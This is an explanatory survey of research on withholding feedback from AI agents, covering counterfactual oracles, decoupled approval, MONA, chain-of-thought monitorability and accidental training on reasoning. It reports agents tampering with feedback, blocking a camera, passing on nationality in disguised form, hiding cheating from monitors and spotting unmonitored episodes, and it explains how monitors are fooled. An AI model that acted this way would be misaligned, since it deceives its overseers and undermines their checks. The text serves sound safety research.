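The gap would disappear if the engineers knew the controller's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it. They would then recognise every empty log as a failed repair and value the policy at −1. Lang and colleagues regard this assumption as unrealistic. A more practical remedy is to model what the evaluators believe when they give feedback and correct for it in training, which improved performance in small experiments. With such a model, the feedback determines the true values up to a constant in some cases, but in others several sets of values fit it equally well, and the agent could still learn a very bad policy.

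### When hiding information helps the human

An agent that shares its overseer's goals should have less reason to hide anything. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that gets the same reward as the person it helps, although only the person knows exactly what that reward is. The paper counts an action as interference if another action would have had the same effects and given the person strictly more information.

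In one example, an assistant installs software with a 50% chance of success and can turn on logging first. The person then decides whether to run an experiment that is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, the person should skip the experiment and get 0. With a log, the person runs it only after a success and expects 0.5, so the best assistant turns logging on. Under RLHF, the assistant could gain by hiding a failure, because its score depends on how things look.

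Even so, Emmons and colleagues found three incentives for a well-meaning assistant to interfere.

An agent can gain by hiding information when it has no other way to pass on what it knows. For example, a person asks for a list of ten versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones will work on the machine. If it can't send a message, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. The person sees fewer versions but can choose safely among them. If they know that the assistant filters the list this way, they also learn more from the short list than they would from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant never needs to interfere with what the person sees if it can send messages freely and the person acts on them as well as possible.

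An assistant can gain by falsifying what its user sees if the user's response reveals a preference. For example, an assistant may need to know whether its user prefers machines built for graphics processors or ordinary machines, when the user is choosing between two ordinary ones. If the assistant makes one of them look like a graphics machine, the user's choice reveals the preference, and the assistant can make better choices for the user later. This incentive disappears if the assistant and user can communicate freely in both directions.

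Withholding information can make a person's choice easier, because people make more mistakes when the options look similar. Suppose one of two settings is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary only identifies the better setting, which is worth 4 on average. Emmons and colleagues assume that the chance of choosing correctly rises with the difference in value $\Delta$, as $1/(1 + e^{-\Delta})$. The person's expected value is then 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because a person using the manual often errs when the difference is only 1. The advantage is small and depends on this model of human error.

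The second case is the hardest to defend outside the model because the assistant shows its user something false. This falsehood raises the user's expected reward only because that reward includes no penalty for being misled.

Emmons and colleagues simulated a person choosing among products after an assistant hid some of them. Each product's value was the sum of two numbers, one visible to the person and the other sometimes visible to the assistant. Hiding products conveyed what the assistant knew but destroyed information that only the person had. The more private information the assistant had, the stronger its incentive to hide products.

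An overseer who sees only a shortened list can't tell whether the assistant removed bad options or evidence of its own failures. If the assistant reports what it removed and why, and keeps the full list available, the overseer can check the filtering and still get most of its benefit. Emmons and colleagues caution that messages take time to read and that people and assistants may misunderstand each other, so some filtering will remain useful even when they can communicate.

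## What happens when overseers withhold feedback on purpose?

Hiding a verdict from an agent does little to change its incentives if training still uses that verdict. An agent with a good forward model can predict the verdict, and training reinforces approved behavior even if the agent never sees the verdict. Withholding has more effect when overseers keep feedback out of training or hide an outcome from the person who judges. Researchers have proposed at least four designs that do this. Each removes a reason to game the feedback but gives up some of the correction that feedback provides.

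### Three things an overseer can withhold

Suppose the engineers on the water line grade every pump start from 0 to 1. They can withhold information at three points.

| What the engineers withhold | Example |
|---|---|
| The verdict, from the controller while it acts | They grade each start but send the controller ⊥ |
| The verdict, from training | They file the grade, and no update to the controller uses it |
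| The outcome, from the judge | An engineer grades the start before the spill meter reports |

If slow starts get an average grade of 0.9 and fast starts 0.2, and training uses the grades, the controller will learn to start slowly even if it only receives ⊥. A controller that plans for high grades will also choose slow starts once its forward model predicts these averages, which it might learn to do from the engineers' manual. If the grades instead appear on a screen and never enter training, the controller can find out what the engineers like, but training doesn't push it towards higher grades.

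A controller that already seeks high grades for some other reason will use whatever it knows about those grades. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test language models for this tendency by giving them contrasting beliefs.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

A published forecast can make itself come true. If investors trust an AI system that predicts a high profit for a company, their money may help to produce that profit. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider systems that can only answer questions, which they call oracles. They worry that a capable oracle would choose answers for their influence on the reader. Their *counterfactual oracle* can earn a reward only when nobody reads the answer:

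1. People ask for a quantity $F$ that they can measure later, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle gives an answer $o$.
3. A random draw occasionally erases the answer.
4. If the answer survives, the oracle's episode ends with a reward of zero, and only then do people read it.
5. If the draw erases the answer, an automatic system waits for the true value of $F$ and scores the answer against it.

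With $I_E = 1$ for an erased answer and 0 otherwise, one suitable reward is

$$R = -I_E\,(F - o)^2$$

The oracle maximizes its expected reward by answering $E[F \mid \text{erased}]$, the value it expects $F$ to have if nobody sees the answer. An unread answer can't influence anyone, so the oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, the oracle, to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, each of which would earn between 0 and 25 if nobody saw a forecast. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the oracle predicts 6, and publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. An oracle scored on its published forecasts would settle on 10.5, because publishing that forecast produces a profit of 10.5.

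The network's error fell to zero on erased questions but not on published ones. By the formula, the average squared error on published forecasts should level off at about 19 if people ask about every company equally often. This inaccuracy is welcome for some questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can then prevent from coming true.

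The oracle also learns slowly, because it gets no feedback on the answers people read. If the draw erases one answer in a hundred, the oracle needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scores, and people lose those 1,000 answers.

The design fails if the oracle can influence the scoring system or the random draw. It can also fail if people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle may predict this and describe a world in which people have read the second one's answer. Someone must also measure the true answer after an erasure. For example, an oracle asked whether a medical treatment works will give a useful answer only if people test the treatment after an erasure.

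*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the oracle uses for planning. People then lose no answers, but the oracle relies more on its model of what would happen if nobody read its answers.

### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Unlike an oracle, which only answers questions, most agents take actions, and an action can corrupt the feedback about it. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) address this by having the agent draw two actions independently from the same policy at each step. The agent carries out one and asks the overseer about the other, then uses the reply to update the policy only on the action it asked about.

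In the water line example, suppose the engineers' approval is 1 for repairing the pump and 0 for resetting the grade register, but a reset adds 10 to any grade the register records. The controller currently chooses each action half the time.

| Action | Recorded grade if feedback concerns the action taken | Average recorded grade if feedback concerns a separately drawn action |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the pump | 1 | 6 |
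| Reset the register | 10 | 5 |

In the last column, both actions gain an average of 5 from resets that happen to occur at the same time. The difference between them is still the engineers' true preference, 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds generally. With $\delta(s,k)$ for the approval of query $k$ in state $s$, and $c$ for the amount that tampering adds, the average policy update is

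$$E\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = E\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big]$$

The term with $c$ vanishes because $c$ depends on the action taken, which the agent drew independently of $k$, and $\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$ averages to zero.

They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stored the agent's feedback, and the agent could push the blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

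| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval rows are for policy-gradient agents. Q-learning agents tampered in 26% of episodes with ordinary approval and 12% with decoupled approval. With decoupled approval, the policy-gradient agents' return was about 7% lower than it might have been with secure feedback. Each figure is an average over only two training runs, and the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, whose approval is more accurate than most people's would be.

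The proof holds only if tampering adds the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. Suppose a reset instead makes the register record 20 for any question about resets and 0 for any question about repairs. The average grades are then 10 for resetting and 0.5 for repairing, so the controller will learn to reset the register. If tampering replaces every grade it affects with the same constant, those grades contain no information.

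### Approving a step without waiting for its outcome

Most of the improvement in Uesato and colleagues' experiment came before they added decoupling, from training the agent to maximize only the approval of its next action. They chose this objective because approval for a single action already reflects its likely consequences. An agent trained this way may still tamper when it has the opportunity, but it has no reason to create opportunities to tamper.

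Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this idea at Google DeepMind. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In its basic form, training reinforces each action only for

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an action with the rewards that follow it. MONA leaves these out, and the overseer has to estimate $r^A$ without seeing what the action led to.

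One test of MONA used a grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 per step, so it can nearly double its score by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. Ordinary training credits the move that blocks the camera with the later extra point. Under MONA, the agent gets no credit for that move from later rewards, and an overseer who sees no use for the move won't approve it.

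*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that ordinary training of neural-network agents in this world produced the camera trick 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7%. MONA produced the trick 0.0% of the time and the intended behaviour 99.9%. Heath took these figures from data that the original team released, so they confirm the published result but don't independently replicate it. Heath did reproduce a simpler version without neural networks.

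A second test had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, review loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewrite. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

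The ordinarily trained model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its performance dropped sharply, so it must have passed on the nationality in a disguised form. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

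The score was lower because the agent followed the rule. In a third experiment, where the model wrote tests for its own code, training with MONA also led to a lower measured reward but better results on hidden tests. But a MONA agent will miss good strategies that its overseer can't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues mention "Move 37" by the Go program AlphaGo, which looked like a mistake to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking.

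MONA's protection depends on approval that isn't based on real outcomes. In a variant of the loan test, approval depended on what a fixed copy of the decision-maker did with each rewritten application. The model soon learned to influence that copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. MONA also does nothing about single actions that deserve a low reward but get a high one, and it leaves the agent with an incentive to mislead whoever gives approval.

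That approval will often come from a learned model. Heath tried this with classifiers that predicted whether a move belonged to the intended behaviour or to the camera trick. The best run showed no camera tricks but completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the failures to too little training, since these agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. It is unclear whether an agent with enough training would learn to exploit the classifiers' mistakes.

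### Keeping a monitor's verdict out of training

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Another model can monitor this text for signs of cheating. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI warned that if a model is rewarded when the monitor finds nothing wrong, it may keep cheating but stop revealing it in its reasoning. Overseers can instead let the monitor read the reasoning but keep its verdict out of training.

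Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, tested what happens when overseers do use a monitor's verdict in training. They rewarded a small model for code that passed two visible tests, and used a hidden third test to check whether the code worked in general. When they also rewarded the model for satisfying the monitor, it cheated less for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then returned to cheating with reasoning that the monitor accepted.

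Uesato and colleagues saw something similar in the apple world with a detector that monitored behaviour instead of reasoning. The detector caught all tampering by an agent that had not been trained against it. An agent trained with a penalty from the detector learned to tamper undetected in 46% of episodes.

After a model is trained against a monitor, a low score from that monitor is weak evidence about the model's behaviour. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) describes training runs in which one monitor's score was at its minimum even though the model exploited a flaw in the task in every run. The paper concludes that developers who train against a monitor need a separate check on behaviour.

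Withholding the monitor's verdict may not be enough to keep a model's reasoning informative. Anwar and colleagues found that the model's reasoning became misleading on mathematics problems and on translating theorems into formal language, even when training rewarded only its answers. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward made the reasoning more misleading.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found the same problem in three models on three tasks. They rewarded the models for the wrong thing, such as exceeding the prompt's word limit. The trained models broke the prompt's instructions 87% of the time on average, but a monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of these cases. The models mostly reasoned about the prompt. Some reasoned about staying within the word limit, then wrote up to three times the limit.

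An accident in the MONA experiments is consistent with this. Farquhar and colleagues mistakenly reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so training rewarded the loan model for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention it, and still passed it on in a disguised form. The researchers suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

### Have AI developers managed to withhold these verdicts?

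Developers have taken up this last design, at least as a goal. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group from AI companies, government institutes and universities, asked developers to consider how their training choices affect a monitor's ability to read a model's reasoning. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI calls this ability an important part of its safety strategy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that decisions about developing and releasing models take it into account. Developers may then have to give up some capability, for example by rejecting a change that makes a model slightly better but its reasoning much harder to read.

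This has proved difficult in practice. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI made a similar mistake with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Graders that could see the model's reasoning scored 1.5% of its training episodes, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

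OpenAI found no sign that this had made its models' reasoning less informative. The reviewer largely agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern. The remaining concern was about effects too small for OpenAI's tests to detect. For example, if a model occasionally mentioned a harmful goal in its reasoning and a grader marked it down each time, a very long training run might teach the model to stop mentioning the goal without affecting its overall monitorability score. The reviewer put the chance that something like this had happened at around 3%.

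Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward function receives. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, the chance that the sample includes none of them is about 0.02%. But an earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. Developers could catch more such errors automatically by changing only the reasoning in an episode and checking whether the reward changes.

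Even with perfect checks, other factors would still influence a model's reasoning. Redwood Research points out that training on outputs can also change the reasoning, and that new models learn partly from text written by older ones, whose reasoning may already be uninformative.

### What withholding gives up

Overseers who withhold a verdict also lose the chance to correct the behaviour it concerns. The coding model cheated less for 400 steps, which shows that a monitor's verdict can help for a while. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that training directly on reasoning may prove better, even if it makes the reasoning less useful to monitors.

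One possible way round this is to train the reasoning without using any monitor's verdict. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning that makes the model's own output easier to predict. For output $o_i$ and reasoning $z_i$, in one of $n$ attempts at prompt $x$, the reward before adjusting for length is

$$\log \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)$$

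If an answer has a probability of 80% given its own reasoning, and 10%, 10% and 20% given the reasoning from three other attempts, the average is 30% and the reward is $\log(0.8/0.3) \approx 0.98$. If the reasoning has no bearing on the answer, the reward is zero. Anwar and colleagues applied this reward to a model that had learned to hide its cheating, and also limited how much the outputs following a given piece of reasoning could change. A monitor's detection rate rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, which still left most of the cheating undetected, and its false alarm rate rose from 2.9% to 3.9%.

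Informative reasoning can also be longer. When the same team used this method on a model trained to reason briefly, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on a set of science questions, but reversed about a fifth of the reduction in length.

Yan and Hewitt did nearly the opposite of withholding feedback by telling the model what its training seemed to reward. They had a language model infer this description from scored examples of behaviour, then added it to the training prompts. This raised monitorability by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure. Some models then said outright that they needed to write faulty code, which helps a monitor but doesn't fix the faulty reward.

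Keeping outcomes from the judge has a different drawback, because an engineer who grades a pump start before seeing the spill meter reading may keep approving starts that cause spills. Farquhar and colleagues cite Liang and colleagues (2025), who take the opposite approach to MONA and show judges the simulated outcomes of an AI system's advice. They do this to reduce flattery, since advice that sounds pleasant may turn out badly. Farquhar and colleagues reply that feedback based on outcomes can reward plans that manipulate those outcomes, so they prefer to address flattery in other ways.

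Withholding feedback can also leave the controller's forward model inaccurate. If the engineers withhold the flow reading along with the grade, the forward model gets no prediction error, and a worn valve goes unnoticed. They can instead train the forward model on the flow reading while keeping the grade out of the policy's training.

Finally, an agent might learn to behave well only in episodes that someone judges. If the engineers grade only daytime starts and the controller has a clock, training gives it no feedback on how to start the pump at night, so its behaviour at night depends on how it generalizes from monitored to unmonitored states. Language models can sometimes detect much subtler cues than a clock. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests.

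### Random and delayed disclosure

An agent can't tell which episodes will be scored if nobody has decided yet. In the counterfactual oracle design, a random draw after the oracle answers determines whether the answer is scored. Similarly, the engineers could let the controller finish a job and only then choose at random whether to judge it.

Suppose the engineers judge 5% of jobs, and the controller gains a reward of 1 by cutting a corner but receives a penalty if they judge that job. The penalty must then exceed 20 to make cutting corners unprofitable. Now suppose the engineers choose which jobs to judge in advance, and their preparations produce some cue, such as extra network traffic, in 90% of the jobs they will judge and 10% of the others.

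| What the controller notices | Chance that the engineers will judge the job | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| No cue exists | 5% | 20 |
| The cue is present | 32% | 3.1 |
| The cue is absent | 0.6% | 172 |

A penalty of 20 no longer deters the controller when the cue is absent, as it is in 86% of jobs. Random selection therefore works only if the judged jobs look like all the others until the controller has finished.

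A grade that enters training the next morning reinforces the same behaviour as one that enters immediately, so delay alone does not change the incentive. But delay lets the engineers finalize the grade before they release the flow reading to the forward model and to whoever wrote the grading rules. The controller then can't raise its grade by tampering with the reading. If the engineers use such readings to revise their rules, however, a falsified reading could lead them to approve the step that falsified it. They should base the revisions on something the controller can't reach, such as an independent gauge on the tank.

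Neither method makes it safe to train on a monitor's verdicts about reasoning. Using a random 5% of those verdicts in training would expose a larger share of episodes than the 1.5% in OpenAI's accident. Developers can instead use the random sample as an audit, comparing the monitor's verdicts with an independent check of what the model did and keeping both out of training. But retraining the model until it passes would select for models that pass the audit. Redwood Research warns that selecting against the reward hacking developers observe may favour kinds they are less likely to notice.
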